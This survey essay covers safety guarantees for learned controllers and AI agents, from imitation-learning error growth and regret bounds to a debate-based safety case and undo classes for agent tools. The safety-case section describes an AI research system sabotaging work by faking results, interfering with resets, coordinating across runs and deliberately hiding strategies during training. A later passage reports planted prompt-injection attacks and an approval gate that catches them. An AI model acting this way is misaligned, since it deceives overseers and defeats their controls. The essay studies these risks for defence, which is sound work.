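Controllers for unstable plants are, unsurprisingly, hard to learn from recordings. More surprisingly, Simchowitz and colleagues found that the imitator's error can grow exponentially even in plants that are stable both by themselves and under the expert's control. Over H steps, the error grows by a factor at least proportional to 1.05^H, which doubles about every 14 steps. The result covers "simple" policies, which react smoothly to the current state alone and whose random noise, if any, is the same in every state.

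The proof uses two plants that look identical in the demonstrations but need opposite corrections. Each has a state with two coordinates, x and y, and the controller can push on both. The numbers below are for one choice of the construction's parameter.

| | Plant 1 | Plant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next x without control | 1.2x + 0.3y | −0.95x + 0.3y |
| Next y without control | −0.3x + 0.6y | 0.6y |
| Expert's push on x | −1.2x − 0.3y | 0.95x − 0.3y |
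| Expert's push on y | 0.3x | 0 |
| Next state under the expert | x = 0, y = 0.6y | x = 0, y = 0.6y |

In the demonstrations, x starts at zero and stays there. In both plants, y shrinks by 40% a step while the expert pushes x by −0.3y. The learner copies that push, but the demonstrations don't show how to react when x is not zero. Suppose the learner settles on a push of ax. The next x is then (1.2 + a)x in plant 1 and (−0.95 + a)x in plant 2. Errors shrink in plant 1 only if a is between −2.2 and −0.2, and in plant 2 only if a is between −0.05 and 1.95, so no value of a works for both. The best compromise, −0.125, leaves errors growing by 7.5% a step in either plant, so an error of a thousandth exceeds 1 after 96 steps.

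Without a controller, plant 1 is stable because a positive x drives y down, and a negative y then pulls x back. The expert cancels this pull and replaces it with a stronger correction, −1.2x. Every demonstration shows the cancellation, so the learner copies it, but the learner doesn't pick up the correction because x is always zero in the demonstrations. Accurately imitating the expert therefore removes the plant's own protection without replacing it.

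In the full proof, some runs start in a separate region where the expert's action follows a complicated curve. The learner can only approximate this curve, and its small error pushes x away from zero. A learner that knew the plant's equations could avoid the problem by considering only policies that keep the plant stable.

Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a four-variable version of this system. They trained policies on 8,192 demonstrations, ran them for up to 32 steps, and measured how far the state strayed in the direction where the expert stays at zero. As training went on, behaviour cloning's error on held-out demonstrations fell while its execution error rose. Sending no commands or random ones caused larger errors at first, but the system damped them. Both ended with smaller errors than every learned policy.

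Doing nothing would not complete a useful task, and the researchers designed this plant to be hard. Foster and colleagues saw no such growth when they cloned a simulated walking robot, which also has continuous actions, so compounding on this scale is a worst case that many systems avoid. Still, a plant's stability is not enough to certify that it will stay stable under a learned controller. A good score on the expert's data will not reveal the problem either, since in this simulation the score improved as the robot got worse.

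### Data from outside the expert's path

A few demonstrations with x away from zero would have shown the learner which of the two plants it had. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that the expert's data are spread smoothly over the region around the path, that the policies are smooth, and that the expert keeps the plant stable, even if the plant is unstable on its own. Under these assumptions, once ordinary behaviour cloning has a small enough error on the data, its execution error grows only in proportion to the horizon.

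The strength of the guarantee depends on how quickly the expert's control loop removes errors. If the loop multiplies an error by ρ at each step, the bound contains the factor 1/(1 − ρ)², which is 100 for ρ = 0.9 and 10,000 for ρ = 0.99. Skilled experts also tend to produce unsuitable training data, because they rarely leave the path.

Developers can push the machine off the expert's usual path during demonstrations, so that the data show how the expert recovers from small disturbances. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) add random noise to the expert's commands before the machine carries them out, but record the commands the expert intended. A learned policy's mistakes affect the machine through the same motors as the noise, so the noise explores most thoroughly the directions in which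 those mistakes would grow fastest.

Zhang and colleagues prove that when half the training runs are noisy and half are clean, the squared execution error is at most proportional to the horizon times the squared error on the mixed data. The system may be unstable, but its dynamics must be smooth and the expert must stabilise it. The clean runs matter because noise makes the system drift away from its normal path, and a policy trained only on noisy runs can keep a permanent error on that path.

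In simulations of a running robot and a humanoid, this single round of data collection did about as well as DAgger, an older method that repeatedly runs the learned policy and has the expert label the states it reaches. Recording the noisy commands instead of the intended ones was "catastrophic". Larger noise helped, up to a limit. Adding noise to the controls is easy in a simulator but risky on a real unstable machine, even with an expert in charge, and Zhang and colleagues accept that the method may not suit highly dexterous robots.

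### Action chunking

Most robots that learn from demonstrations use action chunking. The policy observes the current state, predicts a sequence of actions, and carries out several of them before observing again. Acting without feedback can help when the plant (the system being controlled) is stable, though control engineers usually warn against it. A stable plant damps the robot's errors while the robot is not reacting to them.

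For example, suppose the policy enlarges an error up to fivefold each time it observes the state, while the plant shrinks errors by 10% a step. If the policy observes the state only every 16 steps, the error is multiplied by at most 5 × 0.9¹⁶, or about 0.93, between observations, so it dies out. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the policy executes long enough chunks of actions between observations, the squared execution error is at most a constant times the squared error on the expert's data, however long the run. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the system's constants.

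The guarantee requires the plant to be stable without feedback from the policy. Robot arms often meet this condition because a fast built-in controller moves the arm to whatever position the policy outputs. Zhang and colleagues found chunking "disastrous" on the simulated running robot, which has no such controller. The learned policy must also be stable in some model of the plant, though the model need not be accurate. Zhang and colleagues assume this and leave open how to enforce it.

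Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, measured large gains from action chunking. They also tested policies that choose a new action at every step based on an old observation, with a delay that is either fixed or chosen at random each time. The table gives simulation success rates in per cent.

| Tasks | One action at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
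|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks, such as opening a drawer) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |

Random delays also matched or beat chunking in three tasks on a real robot arm. Delay helps partly because the robot has built up less error in an earlier state, so that state is closer to the demonstrations. Lazzati and colleagues add that people pause and hesitate in ways the current state doesn't explain, and that combining predictions from several past moments works like averaging several models.

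Their theory gives a weaker guarantee than Zhang and colleagues' because it assumes only that the plant does not enlarge errors, not that it shrinks them. A policy that reacts at every step can then double the error each time by adding a wrong action as large as the existing error. Over a chunk of k steps, k wrong actions of that size can add to the existing error, so it can grow by a factor of k + 1. For k = 10, the gain per step falls from 2 to about 1.27, which is still above 1. A fixed delay has the same bound.

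In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) doubt that chunking works in practice mainly because it reduces compounding error. Most policies see only the last one or two camera frames, while human demonstrators remember what they have been doing. A policy that has learned to pause before gripping a table leg cannot tell how long it has paused, so it may never continue. Chunking helps because the policy commits to a sequence of actions that can extend past the pause.

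To test this, Zeng and colleagues replaced the human demonstrator with a program whose actions depended only on what the policy could observe. In all four simulated tasks, the best policies then took a new observation after every action or nearly every action. Longer chunks became useful again when they added pauses and hidden plans to the program in a furniture-assembly task. With only 100 demonstrations, chunks of four actions were best even without hidden plans, which suggests that compounding error matters when data are scarce. With 200 or more, compounding error had little effect.

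These findings are consistent with the exponential bounds. More demonstrations reduce the initial error, so a task can end before the error grows enough to matter, but a longer task may still fail. The experiments also provide little evidence about unstable machines, since a robot arm that pauses over a table leg usually stays roughly where it is.

The disagreement matters for safety because a policy cannot respond to changes during a chunk, such as someone reaching into the workspace. Some leading systems act for half a second to a second between observations. A certificate based on chunking therefore has to assume that nothing important changes within a chunk. Zeng and colleagues avoided long chunks by giving the policy a longer memory. With 1,000 demonstrations of the furniture task, policies that remembered 12 to 20 frames and looked again within three actions succeeded 93.2% of the time,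 compared with 90.6% for the best short-memory policy, which used chunks of six. However, their evidence is experimental and does not limit how far an error could grow in a longer task.

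## Guarantees that assume mistakes can be repaired

Many systems learn by trial and error rather than by imitating an expert. They have to make some mistakes to learn, so no guarantee can rule out mistakes entirely. It can only ensure that the reward lost to mistakes is small compared with the total reward the system collects. This works if each mistake loses a limited amount of reward, which usually means that someone can repair the damage or the system can recover by itself.

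### Regret

Learning theorists measure a learning agent's mistakes by its regret, which is how much worse it does in total than a reference policy, usually the best possible one. If a delivery robot takes a slow route 1,000 times before it settles on one that is a minute faster, its regret is 1,000 minutes.

Under a good guarantee, regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, T. Suppose each step is worth at most one point and regret grows as √T. The agent then loses 100 points over 10,000 steps and 1,000 points over a million, so its average loss falls from 0.01 points per step to 0.001. Theorists call such an agent "no-regret" because its average regret approaches zero, although its total regret may keep growing.

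Most algorithms achieve this by trying everything often enough to learn what it does. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, proved a standard bound for environments in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The diameter D is the average number of steps this takes for the hardest pair of states, if the agent chooses its actions well. With S states and A actions, regret over T steps is at most about DS√(AT), leaving out constants and logarithms. For 10 states, 4 actions and a diameter of 5, this comes to 10% of the maximum reward over a million steps and 1% over 100 million.

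The diameter D is in effect a repair time. After a bad move, the agent needs about D steps to get back to where it should be, so it loses about D points. If even one state has no way out, D is infinite and the bound is useless. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) proves a better bound that grows only with the square root of D, but this bound is also infinite if the agent can get stuck.

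Other guarantees assume that the environment resets to its starting state after each episode, as a video game does, so a crash affects at most the rest of that episode. That assumption is reasonable for a simulated car but not for a real one.

A less obvious solution is to change the scoring so that the reference policy always starts from the agent's current state. If the agent drives off a cliff, its regret then stops growing, because even the best driver could do no better from the bottom. Kosoy (2019) points out in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that, under resets or this kind of scoring, algorithms built to have low regret in a wide enough range of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, where a trap is a state in which the agent keeps losing reward whatever it does next.

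### The Heaven or Hell problem

Without some such assumption, no algorithm can guarantee low regret, however much computing power it has. Kosoy shows this with two environments. In one, action a earns a point at every step, while action b leads to a state that earns nothing forever. In the other, a and b are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can find out only by acting, and by then it may be stuck in the state that earns nothing. If it chooses by tossing a coin, it loses half the possible reward on average, and if it favours either action, it loses more than that in one of the two environments.

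Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. They group approaches to it by whether they assume that errors are recoverable, give the agent prior knowledge of the dangers, or let it ask for help. A control barrier function uses prior knowledge, because an engineer who knows the equations of motion specifies which states the controller should avoid. If nobody can specify the dangers in advance, the agent needs help.

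### Survival as a product

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. At each step the agent sees an input and either chooses an action itself or asks the mentor and takes the mentor's action. The payoff for a step is the probability of getting through it without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The agent never observes these payoffs, because in real life people see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

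The agent's score is the product of its payoffs, which is its chance of surviving the whole run. Its regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own.

Multiplying the payoffs makes the standard much stricter than adding them. Suppose an agent runs a 1% risk at each of 10,000 steps. Its payoffs add up to 9,900 out of 10,000, an average loss that a no-regret guarantee would allow. But its chance of surviving all 10,000 steps is 0.99^10,000, or about 2 in 10⁴⁴. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore require the total regret, not just the average, to approach zero as the horizon grows. An agent could get close to zero over 10,000 steps by taking a one-in-a-million risk at each step, for a total risk of about 1%. Over a longer horizon, it would have to take even less risk per step.

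They first prove that this is impossible in general. If an agent asks the mentor about a shrinking share of its steps as the horizon grows, its worst-case regret approaches 1, even if it knows every input in advance. This means that in some problems the mentor certainly survives and the agent almost certainly doesn't.

In the proof, the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the agent chooses between two actions. This range is divided into many equal sections. In each section, one action is perfectly safe and the other carries a small risk, which is highest in the middle and zero at the edges. An agent that knows the safe action in one section can't infer which action is safe in the next.

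Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. If the risk can change by at most one percentage point when the input changes by 0.01, a wrong action carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average. The agent asks no questions in at least 9,000 sections, so it has to guess there, and about half its guesses are wrong. It takes roughly 450,000 wrong actions, and its chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000. Asking more questions helps only if their number grows as fast as the number of steps. Otherwise the proof can use enough sections to outnumber the questions, but few enough that the small risks still add up.

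Plaut, Zhu and Russell also prove a positive result for mentors whose rule is simple enough to learn. The rule in the earlier proof has 10,000 independent parts, whereas a rule such as "open the valve above a certain pressure" has only one unknown number, which each answer from the mentor narrows down. Theorists measure this simplicity by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the candidate rules can give every possible combination of yes and no. It is 1 for the valve, because no rule of this form opens the valve at a low pressure and closes it at a higher one. The result requires the VC dimension to be finite and the inputs to be random enough. If an adversary can choose the exact inputs, a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, has to be finite.

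The algorithm limits the number of mistakes by keeping a weighted list of candidate rules, asking the mentor at random times, and lowering the weight of rules that don't match the mentor's answers. It limits the harm from each mistake by also asking whenever the current input is far from every earlier input for which the mentor took the action the algorithm is about to take. As the horizon grows, both the total risk and the share of steps on which the algorithm asks approach zero.

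The second kind of question depends on local generalization, the assumption that an action the mentor took in one situation is almost as good as the mentor's own choice in a similar one. Under this assumption, the extra risk is at most L times the distance between the two situations. For example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray usually means about the same cancer risk as a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the assumption could fail for an agent that compared spots only by size.

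### From survival to reward

An agent that copies a mentor in everything that matters for safety can survive and still do its job badly. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues therefore also considers reward, comparing a run by the mentor with a separate run by the agent from the same starting point. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret grows at every later step, so falling into a trap no longer improves its score.

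The proof consists of three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one. It starts with any algorithm that learns by seeing the correct action after every step. The first reduction lets the algorithm learn by asking for the correct action only occasionally. If it asks at random on one step in 50, it makes on average at most 50 times as many mistakes as the original algorithm would make while learning from the same number of answers. An algorithm that never makes more than 20 mistakes would then make at most 1,000 on average.

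The second reduction adds the check for unfamiliar situations. If the agent acts alone only when it is within distance ε of a suitable earlier answer, each mistake adds a risk of at most Lε. If L is 1 and ε is 0.00001, 1,000 mistakes add up to a risk of at most 1%.

The third reduction doesn't change the algorithm. Because the agent never observes payoffs, its survival guarantee holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. The proof can therefore treat entering a given set of states as the catastrophe. An agent that avoids all such catastrophes about as well as the mentor must end up in much the same states, where it can earn much the same reward. This step multiplies the bound on regret by about T, but the result still grows more slowly than T because the survival regret shrinks towards zero.

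Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first no-regret guarantee for an agent that faces irreversible errors and infinitely many possible states. The agent's regret and the number of questions it asks both grow at most in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), apart from a logarithmic factor and some constants, where n is the number of dimensions, or how many numbers it takes to describe a state. The table shows what this formula gives without the logarithmic factor and constants.

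| Dimensions | Exponent of T | Questions as a share of a million steps | Steps needed for the share to fall to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 3% | 10 thousand |
| 2 | 5/6 | 10% | 1 million |
| 5 | 11/12 | 32% | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 21/22 | 53% | 10²² |

The numbers grow so quickly because the agent may need an answer near every state it could visit. Ten points cover a line at intervals of a tenth, but a ten-dimensional cube needs ten billion. A camera image has far more than ten dimensions, so the guarantee is of little use for a robot that works from raw images. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent recorded examples at the start, which would reduce the number of questions. They also note that Ortner and Ryabko found the same exponent for regret in 2012 while assuming that every error is recoverable. The rapid growth therefore seems to come from the number of dimensions rather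 than from irreversible errors.

The guarantee no longer needs a forgiving environment, but it now requires a reliable mentor. The mentor has to answer every question before the agent acts, which is demanding for a person who supervises many systems. The mentor may be imperfect, but the guarantee is only that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor, so a mentor who causes disasters will train an agent that also causes them. In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no safe mentor exists for it.

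The agent also has to recognise when it is somewhere unfamiliar. The proof assumes that the agent measures distances between states perfectly, and nobody knows how to build a detector that can do this. This seems to me the weakest assumption, since an agent that misses an unfamiliar situation won't ask the mentor for help, and the mentor won't know that it should have.

### An advisor for a finite world, and no advisor at all

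In 2019, Kosoy had already proved a guarantee for an agent with an outside advisor in a world with finitely many states. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, one of which must be true. Each describes how the environment works and how the advisor behaves. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, favouring the more likely ones, and follows the best plan for it. It takes an action only if the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. Otherwise, it lets the advisor act and learns from what happens.

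This works because the advisor never takes an action that leads into a trap. In every state, the advisor must also have some small chance of taking the best action, but it can otherwise be mediocre. The agent can eventually do much better than its advisor, whereas Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that their agent will do nearly as well as its mentor.

Kosoy's agent also needs far less help over long horizons. The number of times it hands over control grows as the fourth root of the horizon. Ignoring constants, that is about 32 times in a million steps, compared with about 32,000 for Plaut and colleagues even in one dimension. But Kosoy's constants are large. With ten hypotheses, the worst-case regret bound still allows the agent to lose everything until the horizon exceeds about 7 million steps, even under generous assumptions about the other quantities in the formula. Someone must also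 list the hypotheses, and a real environment may not match any of them.

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that has no mentor. At each step, the agent can either follow an existing policy or abstain. Abstaining earns nothing, while following the policy earns at most one point but can lose any amount. They assume that the policy works well in the most familiar situation and that its reward changes only gradually as situations become less familiar. The agent follows the policy only in situations that are familiar enough and where its experience so far hasn't shown the policy to be harmful. If the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the agent's average regret approaches zero.

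They also prove two limits. An agent that always follows the policy on its first step, however strange the input, can have infinite expected regret. And if every input is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee low regret, because the agent can't learn whether the policy works without risking a disaster. The method replaces the mentor with the assumption that doing nothing is always safe. That assumption holds for a trading program that owns no shares, but not for a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

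### Low-stakes alignment

Researchers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, have used recoverability to split that problem into parts. In 2021 Paul Christiano proposed starting with low-stakes settings, in which any small number of decisions matters little. Only the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it matters. The definition excludes any setting in which an AI system could quickly seize control from people or corrupt its own training.

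In a low-stakes setting, developers can train the system on the decisions it actually faces, so they don't have to foresee rare and dangerous situations. If the world changes, the system will make mistakes for a while, but retraining corrects them before they add up to serious harm. Christiano argued that the main remaining task is to find an objective that rewards the right decisions even when people find them hard to judge.

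*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) restates the formal version. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can change the outcome, and k the number of decisions made before retraining takes effect. With a perfect objective, a system that makes T decisions should do worse than an aligned one by at most about ρk√T.

Suppose an AI system handles refunds, and each bad decision costs at most €10, so a million decisions could cost at most €10 million. If retraining takes effect after 10 decisions, the guarantee limits the total loss to about €100,000. If retraining takes effect after 1,000 decisions, the limit rises to €10 million, which is the most the system could lose without a guarantee.

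ρ includes everything that follows from a decision. If one decision can ruin everything after it, ρ is as large as the total at stake, and the bound fails, just as the bound of Jaksch and colleagues fails when the diameter is infinite. Even in a low-stakes setting, the √T bound is proven only for convex problems, where training can't get stuck in a poor solution. Christiano gave informal reasons to expect something similar for neural networks, whose training problems aren't convex.

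A setting can be high-stakes even when the error rate is low. A system that makes a million decisions with an error rate of 0.01% will make about 100 errors. If each error has a 1% chance of being irreparable, the chance of at least one irreparable error is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Developers could reduce this to about 10% by cutting the number of errors by nine-tenths, or by finding a way to repair nine-tenths of the errors that are now irreparable. An accuracy test would detect only the reduction in errors.

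Christiano accepted that low-stakes settings can still be dangerous. If a society had so many safeguards that every big change took thousands of small steps, an AI system couldn't take over suddenly. But if nobody understood the steps, the situation could still get worse with each one, because people can't repair damage they don't notice.

Some readers objected that the approach leaves out what worries them most, a system that behaves well in training and then does something drastic. Christiano answered that it is worth solving one well-defined part of the problem first. Another worry was that a training method designed for low stakes might itself raise the stakes. Christiano replied that low stakes are a property of the task, so developers can't assume away new dangers that their method creates. This is a good reply, though Christiano conceded that the formal definition doesn't fully separate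 the task from the training method.

A further objection is that continual retraining only moves the difficulty. Developers retrain the system often enough that it never has to handle very new kinds of decisions alone for long, but someone still has to judge those decisions correctly, or the system will learn the wrong lesson from retraining.

### A safety case based on debate

Debate is one proposal for judging decisions that are too hard for people to assess directly. Two AI models argue over whether an answer is right, and a person, or a model that imitates one, decides who won. Proponents hope that honest answers are easier to defend, so that training the models to win would also train them to be honest.

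Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, sketch a safety case for a system trained this way. The system does AI research inside an AI company, and the danger is that it sabotages the work, for example by faking results. It runs for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection, doing what would take a person one or two weeks. It then sends out a research paper, and the company resets the datacentre.

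The argument makes four claims:

1. Training has made the system good at debate.
2. A system that is good at debate gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps that fraction below a limit ε while the system is in use.
4. A system with an error rate of ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

To support the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues define Z as the smallest number of bad actions that would be enough for sabotage. They treat every error as if a skilled saboteur had chosen it. The developer then has to show that the system won't make Z errors in one run.

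Suppose a run has 10,000 actions, the error rate is 0.01%, and sabotage takes ten bad actions. The system makes one error per run on average. If errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in a run is about 1 in 9 million. Without resets, errors from different runs could combine. Over ten runs, the system would make ten errors on average, and the chance of at least ten would be 54%. The safety case therefore depends on resets to keep errors from adding up across runs.

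The guarantee also depends on how the errors are spread. A system that makes no errors in nine runs and ten in the tenth has the same average error rate as one that makes one error in every run, but it succeeds at sabotage in the tenth run. The limit ε therefore has to hold within every run, and a low average over the whole deployment doesn't show that it does.

Buhl and colleagues identify several other ways the argument could fail. The system might interfere with the resets. Separate runs might coordinate without communicating, since they all use the same model and each may be able to predict what the others will do. Continued training might make the system more capable, so that it needs fewer bad actions. A paper might mislead its readers without containing a false statement. As a further safeguard, a version of the model debates each finished paper several times, and the company uses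 the paper only if it passes every time. This helps less if all the debates miss the same kinds of flaws.

For damage that builds up gradually, they suggest a bound of about ρk√T + ρε′T, where ε′ is the error rate that remains after successful debate training. The second term grows in proportion to the number of decisions, because retraining can't remove errors that the objective rewards. For the refund system, an ε′ of 0.01% would cost up to €1,000 per million decisions, which is tolerable only because each refund is small.

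Buhl and colleagues expect random errors by the judges to cancel out during training, and worry mainly about systematic ones. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) give a reason to worry about both in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. They study a learner that never sees the correct answer, only the judge's verdict on each debate. Let d be the number of mistakes that the best learner might make with a perfect judge. They construct problems in which the number of mistakes grows in proportion to d times the number of wrong verdicts. If d is 20, then 50 wrong verdicts could cause on the order of 1,000 mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers, 50 wrong labels cause about 50 mistakes plus some smaller terms.

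In one of their simpler examples, the wrong verdicts fall in randomly chosen rounds. The learner still makes at least 1.5 mistakes on average for each wrong verdict, though with a perfect judge it could average fewer than nine mistakes in total, however long it ran. These are worst cases, and judging errors may do less harm in real debates. But a developer who relies on those errors to cancel out would need evidence that they do.

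The safety case doesn't extend to high-stakes settings. If a single bad action is enough to cause an unacceptable outcome, 10,000 actions with an error rate of 0.01% carry a 63% chance of one, and retraining comes too late to prevent it. Buhl and colleagues suggest using debate to check several possible actions before the system takes one, but they don't think this would fully solve the problem. They also say that current techniques can't yet support a strong argument even for low stakes. One reason is that nobody knows how to show that a model hasn't deliberately avoided some strategies during training to keep them from being reinforced.

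## Software agents, undo and unexpected obstacles

Software agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a file editor, a database or an email program. Regret bounds and low-stakes arguments might suit these agents because some of their mistakes are easy to repair. For example, a backup can restore a deleted file. But many of these tools affect people and systems outside the agent's control, and an "undo" command may not reverse all of an action's effects.

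### What an exact undo requires

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring the exact state that existed before an agent acted. Someone must have recorded that state in full. The agent must already have the authority to write it back without anyone else's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change.

Suppose an agent mistakenly cuts the price of a €100 lamp to €10 in an online shop. If the shop keeps old prices on record and the agent has permission to change them, it can correct the price in a second. But if a customer has bought the lamp in the meantime, correcting the price doesn't undo the sale.

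Waghmare and Sufi sort tools into five reversibility classes and suggest how freely an agent may use each class. Their registry covers 536 tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to software.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing | Act freely | 333 |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the recorded state, which no outsider has seen change | Act, then tell the user | 31 |
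| R2, compensable | A further action, at a limited and known cost, that leaves an acceptable result | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | Help from a person or an outside process, or effort without a known limit | Ask every time | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery is possible, for example after a disclosure | Never act without a person's approval | 115 |

Of the 203 tools that can change something, 115 are in the least reversible class and only 31 allow an exact undo. If these labels are right, a guarantee that assumes mistakes can be repaired fails for more than half of these tools. However, the counts don't measure how often agents use each tool, and the labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi produced with AI assistance.

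Sufi also reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. Of these ratings, 75 (50.7%) matched the registry, 67 were higher (less reversible) and six were lower. The labels are least settled in R1, the class that lets an agent change things without asking. The sample included all 31 tools that the registry puts in R1, but Sufi put only two tools in that class. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might see a change and who would carry out the recovery.

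This check was not independent, because Sufi is a co-author and an AI system proposed 139 of the ratings, which Sufi then approved in batches. Waghmare and Sufi accept that the 50.7% figure measures neither the registry's accuracy nor agreement between independent experts. Their software assigned the expected class in all 738 rule tests, but they derived the expected classes from the same rules, so the tests can't show whether the rules are right.

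### What asking first would cost

The classes are useful only if software enforces them. Waghmare and Sufi built a gate that prompts a person before any action in R2, R3 or R4, and applied it to recordings of 2,158 earlier agent runs. In 949 of these, someone had planted malicious instructions in the data the agent read. The researchers could trace a successful attack to a particular action in 29 runs, and the gate would have prompted a person before that action in all 29. A simpler rule that prompts a person before every action that writes data would have caught 18 of the 29.

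The other 11 depend on the modelling choice to treat visits to unapproved websites as possible leaks once an agent has read some data. If the gate treats these visits as ordinary reading, the count falls back to 18.

In the 1,209 harmless runs, the gate would have asked for approval 1,904 times (about 1.6 times per run), nine more than the simpler rule. Agents had completed their task in 770 of those runs, and the gate would have interrupted all but 119 of them, or about 85%. The mentor in the learning proofs answers every question correctly, but a person who approves hundreds of harmless requests may stop reading them. A recording can't show whether someone would have noticed the dangerous request, or what the agent would have done after a refusal.

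### Undoing an edit after a colleague has made another

Undoing an agent's mistake can do damage if someone else has since worked on the same file. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with four small text files. An agent edited each file, a colleague edited it afterward, and the researchers then tried three ways of reversing the agent's change.

Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's mistake, but it also erased the colleague's work every time. A more cautious method, which restores the copy only if nobody else has changed the file since, kept both edits and referred the case to a person. A third method compared the saved copy with both later versions and removed only the agent's edit. This worked on all four files when the edits were in different paragraphs. When they were on the same line, it too left the decision to a person.

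Trying to undo an agent's action also removed a colleague's work in other tools. In one database test, an agent created a table and a colleague added a row to it. Deleting the table deleted the colleague's row too, yet it returned the database to its starting state. A test that only compares the state before the mistake with the state after the undo would count this as a perfect recovery. In Git, a program that tracks versions of files, the usual command for undoing the last saved change removed the colleague's change from the branch and kept the agent's.

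Restoring a backup to undo a mistake assumes that nobody else has made changes since the mistake. If colleagues edit a shared file once a day on average, at random times, the chance that nobody has touched it is 96% after an hour but less than 0.1% after a week. A backup that is safe to restore immediately may therefore erase colleagues' work if it is restored later.

These tests used small artificial cases chosen to probe particular claims, so they don't show how often recovery fails in practice. They also left out simultaneous edits and crashes. Waghmare and Sufi have no evidence yet that their classes reduce harm in real use.

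### Looking for a way back before acting

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for customer-service agents that can change bookings and orders. Before each action, the gate searches for a way to reverse it, using a handwritten list of how each tool's effects can be reversed and the current state of the customer database.

The list has five tiers, which determine a score between 0 and 1:

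- An exact inverse scores w, the list-writer's confidence in the entry.
- An inverse that works only under a certain condition scores w if the condition holds, and 0 otherwise.
- An action that compensates for the change at some cost scores w × (1 − loss).
- Using something up permanently scores 0.
- An effect on the outside world also scores 0.

For example, if the list-writer is 95% confident that cancelling a booking reverses it at a loss of 10%, the score is 0.855. A sequence of actions gets the lowest score among its steps, and POLAR blocks anything below 0.80.

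Under the weakest-step rule, one irreversible action blocks a whole plan. But a plan with ten steps that each score 0.855 also gets the same score as a plan with one such step. If these scores were independent chances of a successful undo, the chance of undoing all ten steps would be 21%. Kang and colleagues don't present the scores as probabilities, and POLAR never tests the reversal it finds.

The tests of POLAR covered six AI models on simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks, with 150 attempted runs for each combination of model, domain and method. POLAR raised the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. On airline tasks, it raised the four weaker models' scores by 0.11 to 0.18 points out of 1 but lowered the two strongest models' scores. On retail tasks, five of the six models scored lower with POLAR, one of them by 0.24 points. It often blocked retail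 returns and exchanges, which customers may legitimately want.

A further experiment casts doubt on whether POLAR's search for ways to undo changes caused the airline gains. The airline list contains no exact inverses, so when Kang and colleagues restricted POLAR to those, it blocked almost every change. The weak model they tested still gained 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 for the full system, so searching for a way to undo changes did no better here than refusing nearly all of them. The scores also measure completed tasks rather than prevented harm, and nobody checked how many of the 1,745 blocked decisions would have been harmful.

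### Repairing harm afterwards

When prevention fails, an agent might still repair the harm. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BackBench, a set of 50 tasks that begin after an agent has caused harm on a Linux computer. The harms fall into five categories: lost access to a system, financial loss, damaged data, deliberate misuse and security breaches. Each starting situation appears twice, once with a limit of 15 steps and once with 50.

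Li and colleagues collected 1,130 comparisons between pairs of written recovery plans to find out what people want from a recovery. People tended to prefer quick, narrowly targeted repairs to thorough ones. The researchers then trained a small model on these choices and used it to pick the best of ten plans that a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had proposed.

Human judges compared the resulting recoveries in pairs, and Li and colleagues converted their choices into chess-style ratings. Using the trained model to choose plans added 120 points to Claude's rating, meaning judges would prefer a recovery chosen this way to one chosen without the model about 67% of the time. Using a written list of criteria instead added 75 points, or a preference of about 61%. The ratings measure which recoveries people preferred, but not how often the recoveries removed the harm.

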